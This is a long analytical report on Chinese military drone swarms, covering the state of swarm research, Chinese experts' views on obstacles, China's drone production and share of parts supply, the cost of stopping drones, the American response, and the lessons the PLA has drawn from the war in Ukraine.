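Some tests described as real reproduce few of the conditions of combat. In the real-world demonstration from *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real drone chased a simulated evader. Motion capture supplied the drone's position, and a computer on the ground did the processing. Another 2026 paper, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes several pursuers that coordinate their interceptions and recover from failed attempts, but only in simulation. It acknowledges that sensor noise and disturbances could change the result.

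| Experiment | Real drones | Place | Source of position data | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdoucq and colleagues | 10 | Outdoors, in wind | Satellites and a ground station | One intruder flying straight at the group |
| Choi and colleagues | 5 | Indoors and outdoors | Lidar on the drones | None |
| *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* | 4, plus a target | Dense forest | Lidar on the drones | A target that didn't try to escape |
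| Boldrer and colleagues | 3 | Forest | Lidar on the drones | None |
| *AgilePE* | 2 | Empty indoor arena | Motion capture | One drone trained to evade |

The experiments with the most realistic opponents used the fewest drones and the most outside help. None of them tested a group of drones without outside help against an enemy that was trying to win.

### What do Chinese experts say?

Chinese specialists have described many of these problems themselves. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16.

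Several of the articles deal with communications. A remotely controlled drone needs a link to its operator, but drones in a swarm must constantly share data with one another, which puts far more load on a network. Jamming can cut links to ground stations, and satellite links can be slow. Proposed remedies include 5G and networks that reorganise themselves when they lose a drone. Some experts would rather make each drone more autonomous so that it needs fewer messages.

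China also lacks recent combat data for training these weapons, because it hasn't fought a war for more than four decades. Its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a weapon trained on them may behave differently in battle. Some naval academy researchers complained that the military still keeps part of its data on paper. Even combat records would be hard to use, because confusion and enemy deception make it difficult to label what happened.

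The experts also doubted the quality of Chinese sensors and their ability to tell military from civilian ships in crowded waters. Some wrote that AI could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants. The experts pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, and that China lacked standards for the tests it could do. Bresnick concludes from their arguments that a drone needs testing alone and then again in a swarm. Two drones that each fly perfectly alone can still collide if both dodge to the same side.

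These articles don't measure what the PLA can do. As Bresnick notes, many of the writers have no access to secret work, and those with access are unlikely to publish it. Censorship probably removes some criticism. But criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, so the writers had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

Test ranges are a problem in the United States too. Most commercial drone firms there lack access to places where they can refine their products under the conditions they might face in the field, according to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*.

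Most of the experts in Bresnick's study thought the United States was ahead in military AI. But in 2021 the PLA identified swarms as an area where it could aim to surpass the Americans, even though its drone technology was inferior overall, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a study by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank.

*A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information*, the Chinese survey of swarm combat from April 2024, shows that the algorithms accounted for little of this. It found that the models were too simple, the simulated opponents adapted poorly, and most experiments assumed ideal conditions. Only two of the six group combat methods it compares allow for incomplete information. One of the other four is a version of pigeon-inspired optimization with "competitive learning", the technique in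 Beihang's 2021 patent application.

Researchers have since begun to work on these weaknesses. Northwestern Polytechnical University's May 2026 simulation included jammed radios and blinded cameras. In *Scalable Pursuit–Evasion Game for Multi-Fixed-Wing UAV*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to make learned tactics work in battles ranging from three against three to twelve against twelve. The team, led from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, divided each battle into one-on-one fights so that the software didn't have to learn every size separately. They report high win rates at all the sizes.

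In its September 2026 assessment of the field, the China Electronics Technology Group institute claimed more progress than most earlier writers had, but it still listed adapting to an opponent as a gap. If the institute is right, Chinese engineers have made more progress on keeping a swarm together than on using it to fight an enemy.

### Can an unfinished swarm be useful?

An army can use a swarm before it solves all these problems. Ukrainian units had used small swarms in combat more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication. Eight drones have at most 28 links between them, so small groups avoid much of the communications problem. Mike Studeman, a former commander of the US Office of Naval Intelligence, told the publication that the most sophisticated swarms have "many miles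 to go" but that there are plenty of reasons to fear the present ones.

A little coordination can make a swarm much more effective. Suppose ten drones each pick one of ten fixed targets at random. On average, they will cover only six or seven targets, because some will pick the same one. If they divide the targets among themselves before they lose contact, they can cover all ten. After that, they need to communicate only if the targets move or some of the drones are lost.

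Large numbers of drones can be useful with even less autonomy. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* says recent Iranian and Ukrainian drone attacks relied on mass and audacity, whereas American programmes seek an advantage from drones that adapt. Chinese experts also see benefits that don't require a perfect swarm, and Ditter lists fewer casualties, cheaper aircraft and easier operator training among them.

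Armies can also use partly autonomous drones alongside older weapons, such as missiles, that remain available if the drones fail. Singsit (2026) reports in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* that the US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany in November 2026 that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems.

Sending more drones helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of 20 drones has a 15% chance of reaching its target, the chance that at least one gets through is about 96%. But drones of the same type use the same radios, sensors and software, so one kind of interference or one mistake in recognising targets could affect them all. If such a failure stopped every drone in half of all attacks, the chance of at least one getting through would fall to about 48%, and adding more identical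 drones could not raise it above 50%.

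## How many drones can China build?

Extra drones can make up for some of a swarm's weaknesses, and China has the world's largest drone industry. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese factories can make a million or more drones a year. Official figures suggest they can make several times that many civilian drones, but there is no reliable public figure for military ones.

### A million of what?

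Neither Brane Space nor the other freely available accounts of the article give a source for the figure of one million drones or specify whether these are consumer or military aircraft. The Ukrainian summary *How China's Drones Are Learning from Hawks to Transform Modern Warfare*, from 112.ua, adds only that American factories make tens of thousands.

Chinese companies delivered more than 3.17 million civilian drones in 2023, according to a vice minister quoted in Xinhua's *China's general aviation manufacturing industry burgeons* (2024). They exported 3.29 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to a trade monitor from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that they exported more than 2.4 million in the first half of 2026, about 25% more than a year earlier.

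Sales within China add to the export total. The country's aviation authority had nearly 3.29 million drones on its register at the end of 2025, up 51% in a year, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of about 1.1 million. Together with nine months of exports, it makes 4.4 million drones, not counting exports in the last three months of the year. The estimate is rough, because owners may register old drones and exporters may sell from stock. Xinhua's *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-2025* (2026) gives a larger official figure of 5.29 million units, but this appears to be a running total of registered products rather than one year's output.

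The drones exported in those nine months of 2025 sold for $2.12 billion, or about $640 each. That is roughly the price of a camera drone, so the export figures are weak evidence of the PLA's supply of weapons.

The only public claim of a military order on the same scale is weak. An unnamed representative of Poly Technologies, a state-owned arms company, told Defence Blog that the government had ordered almost a million light attack drones for delivery by 2026 (*China places massive order for kamikaze drones*). The representative gave no model or specifications and had a commercial reason to make the company sound busy.

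Plans for larger attack drones involve much smaller numbers. The AVIC subsidiary that makes the Cloud Shadow jets shown at the Zhuhai airshow plans to build 10,000 a year at first, on production lines that could eventually make 100,000. In *China's Shahed-Like Drones Point To A Potentially Alarming New Scale*, Newdick (2026) notes that these are the maker's own figures and sees no sign that China has ordered close to that many. It is also unclear how many of the drones' small jet engines China can produce.

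The largest military drones are rarer still. AVIC's drone company in Chengdu, which makes the Wing Loong series, reported revenue of 3.02 billion yuan (about $420 million) for 2025, more than four times its 2024 revenue, in its preliminary results (中无人机, *2025 年度业绩快报公告*, 2026). If all the 2025 revenue had come from aircraft sold at $2 million each, the company would have sold only about 210.

At the other extreme, Martin Feldman and Gene Keselman argued in July 2025 that Chinese civilian factories could retool within a year and then make a billion weaponised drones annually, according to Asia Times. Batteries might not prevent this, since a billion drones with 100 watt-hours each would need 100 gigawatt-hours, less than a tenth of China's current annual output of lithium-ion batteries. But giving each drone a kilogram of explosive would take a million tonnes, about as much as 90 million modern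 artillery shells contain. The estimate is therefore better evidence of the capacity of China's electronics factories than of how many usable weapons they could deliver.

A million small drones is no longer an exceptional number for a country at war. Ukraine expects to build 5 million in 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*). China's more unusual advantage is that it makes so many of the parts in other countries' drones.

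### Why do estimates of China's market share differ?

Most estimates of China's share of the consumer drone market fall between 80% and 90%. BGR takes its figure of roughly 90% from a 2025 paper by AUVSI, an American trade association for makers of unmanned vehicles. *AS CHINA BUILDS UP DRONE CAPABILITY, TAIWAN & U.S. STRUGGLE* (Margaronis and Policarpo, 2026) quotes a Small Wars Journal article that gives nearly the same share for "commercial" drones.

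Some lower figures for market share cover only DJI, the Shenzhen company that leads the market. Small Wars Journal gives DJI nearly 70% of the global market, and a Hoover Institution study of drone warfare gives it 76% of the market for small commercial drones. Both figures are consistent with a 90% share for all Chinese companies.

China's market share also depends on whether it is measured by the number of drones sold or by their value. Suppose Chinese companies sell 90 of every 100 drones at $640 each, and their rivals sell the other ten at $1,440 each. The Chinese companies would have 90% of the market by number but 80% by value ($57,600 of $72,000). Some writers also use "commercial" for any drone on sale to the public, and others only for drones that businesses use. The sources rarely explain which measure or definition they use, so the gap between 80% and 90% is not evidence that China's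 position has changed.

These market shares don't measure military production. A company can dominate the market for consumer camera drones without making weapons, and market surveys miss many of the drones that armies buy.

### Who makes the parts?

A small electric drone needs motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a flight controller, the circuit board that keeps the aircraft steady by adjusting the speed of each motor. According to a 2025 paper from RUSI, a British defence think tank, Chinese motors, flight controllers and sensors are ubiquitous, and China is dominant in the magnets used in the motors.

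Reliable figures exist for only some of the parts. The battery and magnet shares in the table are International Energy Agency estimates for all uses, including cars.

| Part | China's position | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | Over 90% of the strongest rare-earth magnets | Small drone motors use a tiny part of the total |
| Batteries | Over three-quarters of lithium-ion output | Drones need lighter packs that release power faster than most car batteries |
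| Motors | Ubiquitous in small drones | No reliable world share |
| Flight controllers | Ubiquitous in small drones | Many Chinese boards use European chips |
| Cameras and other sensors | Dominant, according to RUSI | Japan's Sony leads in image sensors |
| Radios | Large supplier | No reliable world share |

RUSI also calls China dominant in mature semiconductors, the older types of chip that control motors and manage power. That may be too strong, since common estimates put China's share of the world's capacity to make these chips at around a third. But a country can depend heavily on Chinese circuit boards even if the chips on them come from elsewhere.

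BGR reports that 88.9% of the components in Ukraine's drones come from China. The figure is less exact than it looks, because BGR doesn't say whether it measures the number of parts or their value. A drone with 20 cheap Chinese parts and one expensive American camera could be 95% Chinese by number of parts but less than half Chinese by value.

### Export controls

China can put pressure on other countries by limiting their supply of drone parts. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, radios, lasers and infrared cameras, and banned the export of any civilian drone for military use. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare-earth elements and some magnets that contain them.

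Targeting a single company can work faster. In late 2024 China blacklisted Skydio, a Californian drone maker that had sold to Taiwan. Although Skydio assembled its drones in the United States, it relied on Chinese suppliers, and losing them forced it to ration batteries, according to Inbox.lv's *China Catastrophically Outpaced the U.S. in the Drone War*, a summary of another Journal article.

Controls on a whole country are easier to evade. Ukraine still gets most of its components from China because parts for toys and weapons look the same and can pass through many dealers. The controls also give other countries a reason to build their own factories. Taiwan made about 10,000 drones in 2024 and over 120,000 in 2025, according to StrategyPage's *Taiwan a Major Drone Producer*, which attributes much of the growth to European buyers looking for an alternative to China. It also reports that Taiwan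 exported 136,000 drones to Europe in the first quarter of 2026 alone, which makes the Taiwanese government's target of 180,000 a year by 2028 look out of date.

### From civilian factories to the PLA

The simplest way for the PLA to get drones from civilian factories is to buy them. It already buys from many private companies, and its soldiers can fly ordinary camera drones for reconnaissance without modifying them. Military drone makers can also buy the same motors and batteries as toy makers, at prices that civilian demand has pushed down.

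State policy increases this supply. Chinese officials use the term "low-altitude economy" for business in the air below about 1,000 metres, such as drone deliveries, crop spraying and air taxis. The government's annual work reports promoted it in 2024 and 2025, and the recommendations for the next five-year plan include it. China's aviation authority forecast that the market would be worth 1.5 trillion yuan in 2025 and over 3.5 trillion by 2035, according to Xinhua reporter 唐 (2025). Those totals include much more than drones, so they don't measure drone production.

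Liangping, a district of Chongqing, is adapting its car industry to make drones. "We are using automobile assembly lines to define drone production," a local official said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026). The district has 8,000 square kilometres of airspace for testing drones, and wants to use Chongqing's car and motorcycle suppliers to lower costs. Car makers are good at producing a single design quickly and with few defects, but drone designs can change every few months in wartime, and a line built for one model may then need new tooling.

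*The Air-Land Littoral* (2026), an article by analyst Dorsel Boyer on a US Army blog, argues that the low-altitude economy gives China a deep reserve of drones for ground combat. The argument is strongest for pilots, repair workshops and spare parts, which an army can't create quickly. It is weaker for the drones already in civilian hands, because collecting a million drones of different models, ages and conditions would be slow, and commanders would then have to find compatible batteries and software.

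In a September 2026 study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Seth Hosford treats civilian research as a guide to future military equipment. Hosford considers China far ahead in batteries and points to a May 2026 paper on lithium-sulphur cells that describes large gains in energy for the same weight. Such batteries could let both delivery and military drones fly farther or carry more. Hosford also sees progress in data links, stealth coatings and protection against false navigation signals. This research indicates what engineers are trying to do, but a laboratory battery may never go into production, and Hosford says the gain depends on the paper's theory holding up.

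More direct evidence of ties comes from a study of a large civilian drone fair in Shenzhen, *Civilian Skies, Military Ties*. Burke and Grumbach (2026) found that exhibitors' connections with the government, and especially with defence, increased markedly after they first attended. The fair may introduce companies to military buyers, or companies may attend once they are big enough to seek government work and would have made the same connections anyway.

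### What doesn't transfer easily?

Range is the most obvious limit. A camera drone that flies at 15 metres per second for 40 minutes covers 36 kilometres in still air, and less with a heavy load. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a ship or aircraft would have to carry such drones most of the way. Drones that fly longer need wings, fuel and often an engine, which a factory for small electric drones doesn't make.

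The radios in consumer drones are also a weakness. They use public frequencies that a jammer can easily cover, and their makers design them for places like parks and building sites. Military radios need strong encryption and ways to avoid or resist interference, and equipment with both is heavier and more expensive.

Warheads need explosives factories, safe storage and fuzes that go off reliably and only when they should, so a phone company can't make them just by changing its production line. Quality control also differs from that for consumer drones, which a shop can replace if they're faulty. A soldier may have only one chance to use a drone, perhaps after its battery has lost capacity during years in a cold warehouse. Because stored drones deteriorate, the ability to make 100,000 new ones a month may be more useful than a stockpile of a million old ones.

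An October 2025 study by CCID, a think tank under China's industry ministry, covers medium and large drones, air taxis and anti-drone equipment. CCID warns that the civilian industry still depends on others for core technology and lacks infrastructure. China has a near monopoly in small drones, but the larger aircraft need a different class of engines, materials and chips.

### The price of stopping a drone

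Cheap drones can cost a defender a lot of money even if it destroys them all. According to the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, the drones that Yemen's Houthi movement launched at ships cost Iran, their supplier, $2 million, while the US Navy fired $140 million worth of SM-2 missiles at them.

$140 million / $2 million = 70

The defence therefore spent $70 for every dollar's worth of attacking drones. The ratio can be even worse on land. The Cipher Brief compares a $3 million Patriot missile with a $1,000 drone.

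These ratios leave out the value of what the missile protects. If a missile costs $2 million and the ship is worth $2 billion, firing the missile is worth the money when it lowers the chance of losing the ship by more than 0.1 percentage points, even before counting the lives of the crew. The Houthi comparison also compares the supplier's cost for the drones with the Navy's purchase price for the missiles, and the two figures may not include the same expenses.

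With cheaper interceptors, the defender can spend less than the attacker. Vernon writes in *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, a personal blog, that small racing-style drones in Ukraine costing no more than a few thousand dollars destroy attack and reconnaissance drones worth $30,000 to $200,000. If stopping a $30,000 drone takes three $3,000 interceptors, the defender spends $9,000, less than a third of the drone's cost. A jet such as the Cloud Shadow would be much harder for a small propeller drone to catch.

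Money may matter less than the number of missiles in stock. Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of its newest Patriot missiles in 2025. If China really built 10,000 Cloud Shadows a year, it would make about 16 for each of those missiles. No increase in the Pentagon's budget could close that gap in the first weeks of a war.

### The American response

The United States is trying to build cheap attack drones of its own. The Journal's January article mentioned a new long-range American attack drone that costs $35,000, according to Brane Space. The price and description fit LUCAS, which the Arizona company SpektreWorks modelled on Iran's Shahed. The Pentagon could buy about 85 for the price of one Patriot missile.

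Small quadcopters that American companies sell to the military can cost over $15,000, at least three times as much as Chinese ones, according to Inbox.lv. Part of the difference comes from scale, since a company that makes only a few thousand drones has to recover its design costs from those sales. CSET's *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* found that most American drone makers are small private firms that rely on venture capital. It also found large gaps in the public data on their manufacturing capacity, so even the figure of "tens of thousands" a year is uncertain.

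In June 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders, one directing agencies to promote American drone exports and the other limiting government purchases of drones linked to the Chinese government, according to *China's burgeoning drone arsenal shows power of civil-military fusion* (Defense One, 2025). Bans on finished drones are easier to enforce than bans on parts. The Pentagon's Blue UAS programme approves drones that meet its rules on foreign components and was meant to help domestic makers, but BGR reports that American drones still rely largely on Chinese motors.

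Feldman and Keselman think the motor problem is solvable because the United States has experience machining motors. They also think suppliers of car cameras could switch to drones. They consider batteries and circuit boards harder because American capacity is too small. In War on the Rocks, they propose reaching a million drones a year within 12 months, ten million in the third year and 100 million in the fifth. Production would have to more than triple every year for four years, and they concede that even this wouldn't fully close the gap with China.

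Such growth would also need buyers. US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll has said that the army plans to buy at least a million drones over two or three years, up from about 50,000 a year. The Pentagon has reportedly talked to General Motors and Ford about mass production. Zhang Guoxi, a Chinese scholar, took the talks as a sign of deep weakness in American industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (2026). But Liangping is also using car factories for mass production, so the talks are not necessarily a sign of weakness.

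On September 30, 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would link the buying of drones more closely to their use. Engineers would work directly with the troops who use their machines, and front-line units would have more say over spending, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Each military department would also create career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons.

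*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that set the first deadlines for the command. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by January 7, and have the command operating in an initial form by October 1, 2027. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does. A single buyer with a steady budget could give manufacturers enough confidence to build bigger factories, but Congress must pass a law to create a new unified command. If it doesn't, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

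## What has China's military learned from the war in Ukraine?

Engineers and troops in Ukraine already have the close contact that the Pentagon wants from its new command. Companies there rapidly modify their drones after hearing from troops at the front, according to *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* (Buzzard, 2026). Buzzard made more than 30 trips to Ukraine as head of the American and NATO commands that support its army. Chinese officers and engineers have to follow the war from outside, mostly by reading about it.

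### Piloted drones and a few swarms

The war is fought mainly with drones that people fly one at a time. A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends live video to its pilot, who steers it into a vehicle or a soldier. Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The 2025 figure is 900 times the 2022 figure, although the centre calls this a 900% increase.

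The best public evidence of drones coordinating with one another in Ukraine is still the Journal's 2025 report on more than 100 Ukrainian missions with small swarms. In one attack, soldiers chose the target and three drones autonomously coordinated when each would strike. The number of missions doesn't show how many succeeded or whether three good pilots would have done as well. In June 2026, the Institute for the Study of War found that both armies were still only experimenting with swarms and that first-person-view drones dominated the battlefield.

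### What do Chinese writers take from the war?

*Quelles sont les leçons de la guerre en Ukraine* (Bloj, 2026) reports that the PLA sees the war in Ukraine as a "transitional phase" before the large-scale use of AI and drone swarms. An article of March 25, 2026 in the PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, follows this reasoning. It correctly identifies jamming as a limit on drones in Ukraine and predicts that AI will overcome it by letting drones operate in swarms.

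ISW thinks the PLA is interpreting the war to fit its own plans. Two weeks earlier, the PLA Daily had praised Rubikon, the Russian centre that develops drone tactics and passes lessons between the front and the designers, but left out its use of cheap drones. Another commentary cited multimillion-dollar American aircraft as evidence that unmanned warfare doesn't necessarily cost less. NIDS, the Japanese defence institute where Iida works, cites the American scholar Joel Wuthnow's similar judgement that the PLA saw the war as confirming its existing doctrine.

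The same newspaper has also published the opposite view. On March 17 it ran an article on winning by quantity, which McCauley (2026) analyses in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. Its authors recommend cheap, mass-produced drones over a few high-performance weapons. They don't mention Ukraine, though McCauley thinks the war influenced them. Their argument rests on Lanchester's square law, which makes a force's strength proportional to the square of its numbers. If two sides are equally good at hitting each other and fight to the end, the larger side keeps:

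survivors = √(A² − B²)

Here A is the size of the larger side and B the size of the smaller. When 100 drones fight 60, the law predicts that 80 of the 100 survive, because √(10,000 − 3,600) = 80. A side with half as many drones as its opponent would need each one to be four times as effective to draw.

The law assumes that a drone can keep shooting after it hits a target. An FPV drone blows itself up, so it can hit at most one target, and doubling the number of drones at most doubles the damage. Numbers matter more against a defence that can run out of missiles. If the defenders can stop 50 drones, doubling an attack from 60 drones to 120 raises the number that get through from ten to 70.

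Russia uses this arithmetic when it attacks Ukrainian cities with drones, cheap decoys and missiles at the same time. China has a possible equivalent in its old J-6 fighters. ISW cites a Reuters report that China has converted more than 200 of them into one-way attack drones, each of which could draw a defensive missile meant for a more capable weapon. But reports of such conversions go back more than a decade, so China didn't get the idea from the war in Ukraine.

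Chinese state media noticed early that Russia was steering some drones through optical fibre, which unwinds behind the drone and carries video and commands that jammers can't block. Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield* cites coverage in the PLA Daily and the state news agency Xinhua from November 2024 and January 2025, by which time such drones had destroyed an American-made Abrams tank. Xinhua also described Russian pilots using one drone to break through a tank's protective mesh with a grenade, then a second to strike the gap.

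Software can also counter jamming. Some drones in Ukraine can lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres after the pilot has lost the video feed. This is much simpler than the swarming the PLA Daily expects, because each drone has to recognise only its own target and doesn't need to track the others.

### Which lessons have reached the troops?

*Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces how quickly Chinese analysts spot a new tactic and how the PLA then puts it to use. It draws on more than 90 Chinese texts from July 2022 to August 2026, taken from 45 publications, including the journals of missile, ship and aircraft makers. For five developments, including fibre-optic drones and attacks by unmanned boats, Lee and Bondar looked for the first use in combat, the first Chinese analysis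 and the first public sign in PLA training or equipment. According to the South China Morning Post, Chinese analysts usually described a tactic within four months, but training, equipment and organisation usually took a year or more to change.

The fastest apparent case of the PLA learning from the war followed Ukraine's "Spiderweb" operation of June 1, 2025, in which drones launched from inside Russia hit Russian bomber bases. Four and a half months later, a PLA brigade practised repelling a drone attack, with more than 20 drone operators taking part. Lee and Bondar infer a connection between the two, but state television's reports on the drill didn't mention Ukraine, and the brigade may have planned it before June.

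The navy was much slower. It held its first known drill against unmanned boats in August 2025, 35 months after a Ukrainian one washed ashore near Sevastopol. Frigates from the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, fired live ammunition at such boats in April 2026.

Lessons about defence were the first to influence China's military equipment. Many of the Chinese writers treated the strikes on Russian ports and airfields as a preview of attacks on China. One result may be the Hurricane 3000, a truck-mounted microwave weapon that Norinco designed to disable drones' electronics. Norinco claims a range of three kilometres, according to Morris and colleagues, who also describe plans to use the weapon alongside lasers and guns. An army can adopt such a weapon more easily than a new way of fighting because it doesn't have to change who gives the orders.

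Chinese troops have also put some lessons about attack into practice. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, has trained with FPV drones. The PLA has tried fibre-optic drones in exercises, according to Militarnyi's *CSIS* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the study. The PLA has also introduced ground robots inspired by Ukraine's to carry supplies, Defense One (2024) reported.

| Lesson | Visible in training, organisation or equipment | Still missing or mainly in articles |
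|---|---|---|
| Defence against drones | Drills on land and at sea; lasers and microwave weapons | Results against a mass attack |
| Control despite jamming | Fibre-optic drones in exercises | Swarms that use AI to work without radio |
| Cheap drones in large numbers | FPV training in the People's Armed Police | FPV companies in ordinary army brigades |
| Rapid redesign | New courses, and a faculty of unmanned and intelligent engineering opened in September 2026 | Troops and factories changing a design together within weeks |
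| Faster decisions | No clear public example | More authority for junior commanders |

ISW suggests watching for FPV companies in the brigades, because they would show that the PLA has accepted cheap piloted drones as a central weapon. Such companies would need far more pilots than a small specialised force.

### Learning through Russia

Lee and Bondar think the larger problem for China is how to test new ideas without the pressure of war. Delay makes this problem worse, because opponents may already have a countermeasure to a tactic that reaches PLA training a year after its first use.

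Russia can pass on some of what China lacks. Bloj, citing The Economist, writes that Chinese soldiers have trained for two years in drone piloting and urban combat at a military complex in Volgograd. Ukraine's military intelligence service says that more than 550 Chinese troops have trained in Russia (Zakharchenko and Chiu, *Hundreds of Chinese Troops Trained in Russia*, 2026), and that more than 180 Russians trained in China in November 2025 alone. Ukraine has an interest in publicising these ties, but Reuters' *Russia Approved Secret Military Training for China, Sources Say* (2026) supports part of the account, citing sources who said that Russia's defence minister had personally approved the training in China. Beijing denies that this training took place.

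Even if the Ukrainian count is right, 550 people are very few in an army of about two million. They would matter mainly as instructors.

Larger exercises let more Chinese units see Russian methods. Chinese troops took part in Russia's Centre-2026 exercise, in which Russia said it used more than 500 drones, according to a summary of a Telegraph report by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The drones included jet-powered attack models that fly at over 480 kilometres per hour. Ukraine's president says his forces shoot down only about 55% of these. Chinese state media reported that what they called swarms passed targets to ground troops.

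China also hears Russia's account of the war. ISW describes the Russian army as full of "yes-men" who avoid reporting bad news, so Chinese trainees may hear more about what worked than about what failed. *A Marriage of Convenience?* (Maggard, 2026) finds that China appears to hold back from joint weapons work with Russia that doesn't serve its own technological ambitions. One of the paper's case studies of shared design work covers drone-swarm launchers and involves Norinco and the Russian rocket maker SPLAV.

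### Where does the comparison with Taiwan fail?

Both armies in Ukraine launch small drones from trenches and cellars along a front of roughly 1,200 kilometres. The Taiwan Strait would put at least 130 kilometres of water between pilots in mainland China and targets in Taiwan. A small drone couldn't cross it under fibre-optic control, because the fibre weighs about a kilogram for every ten kilometres, and 13 kilograms is more than most FPV drones can lift.

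T2COM (2025), the US Army's training and modernisation command, expects the PLA to use large drones to find ships and missile batteries around Taiwan. The large drones could pass targets to small truck-launched drones such as the CH-901, which would attack air-defence radars and artillery. But the CH-901's published radio range is only about 15 kilometres, so the trucks would have to cross the strait first or another aircraft would have to relay the signal.

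China is building carriers to bring drones closer to their targets. ISW lists the Sichuan, an assault ship with a catapult that can launch large drones, and the Jiutian, a flying carrier that, according to Chinese sources, could coordinate 100 smaller ones. Both shorten the distance small drones must fly, but a single missile could destroy a carrier and everything on board. Ukrainian pilots spread that risk by launching from thousands of sites.

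Weather matters more over open water, where a drone has nowhere to land and wait. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would take 1.8 hours to cross 130 kilometres in still air and 4.5 hours against a wind of 12 metres per second. Many small electric drones can't stay up for even 1.8 hours.

Ukraine has also had more than four years to redesign its drones. China would presumably try to take Taiwan in weeks, before the United States could bring in most of its forces, so it would fight largely with the drones and tactics it had on the first day. Rapid redesign would matter much less than the size of the stockpile. But Russia also planned a short war, so China can't safely ignore the value of rapid redesign.

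The lesson about exhausting air defences may apply best to a war over Taiwan. Ukraine has learned to save its best missiles for the hardest targets and use cheaper weapons against drones. Taiwan relies heavily on Patriot and its own Sky Bow missiles, has no comparable experience and would have to bring in replacement missiles by sea or air. ISW expects the PLA to use swarms to wear down these defences so that Chinese missiles can get through.

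If China invaded Taiwan, its fleet would also face drone attacks, as Russia's has in the war with Ukraine. An American plan known as "hellscape" would fill the Taiwan Strait with drones to delay an invasion fleet. China's navy was late to start drills against unmanned boats, and that may matter more than its progress with swarms.

### Delta and the chain of command

Another lesson concerns who may order a strike. Between July 30 and November 2026, the PLA Daily ran at least four articles on giving front-line commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post.

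Delta, the Ukrainian army's battle-management system, combines information from many sources into a shared picture of the battlefield and exchanges data with other systems, including one popular with the artillery, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of China's Air Force Research Institute wrote on November 2 that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower" and that Delta lets small units strike targets in their assigned area without asking again, if a superior has delegated the authority beforehand.

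In an October 18 commentary, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin complained that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities while seeking approval "level by level". If a drone finds a truck moving at 40 kilometres per hour and three levels of command each take three minutes to approve an attack, the truck will have gone six kilometres by the time approval arrives. Shi and Zhao proposed that a unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, but they would keep larger operations under central command. They also pointed out that a unit which already has authority can fight on after its headquarters is destroyed.

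American analysts doubt that the Party will allow much of this. A PLA commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, and a Party committee oversees major decisions. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) conclude in *Peace Disease* that this arrangement could slow the PLA's reactions and discourage initiative. They also expect the PLA to have difficulty with targets that nobody planned for, the kind Delta helps units to hit. Their conclusions draw partly on interviews with foreign officers who have dealt with the PLA. In May, Small Wars Journal (2026) found that better technical training for sergeants had not changed the leadership culture, because officers under political supervision still made the decisions.

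Purges add to the risk officers take when they act on their own initiative, since one who departs from policy and fails could be accused of disloyalty. ISW counts more than 100 senior officials expelled since 2022, about 60% of them from the operational rather than the political side.

Some evidence suggests that the Party may be willing to let commanders decide more for themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* finds that the PLA now treats front-line commanders' ability to plan for themselves as critical, and the official newspaper is unlikely to have promoted the idea for months against the leadership's wishes. The rule that Xu and Feng describe would also take less control from the Party than it may seem to, since a superior still sets the area and the conditions in advance. Party control isn't the only obstacle to a system like Delta either,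 since the US Army has no commissars and its secretary still told the Senate that it couldn't match the Ukrainian software.

So far this is evidence of what the PLA wants from its officers, and the repeated calls for initiative suggest that they aren't showing enough of it. An exercise in which a captain attacked without asking permission, made a mistake and kept the job would be better evidence of the Party's intentions than another article.

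## Who decides when a Chinese drone swarm kills?

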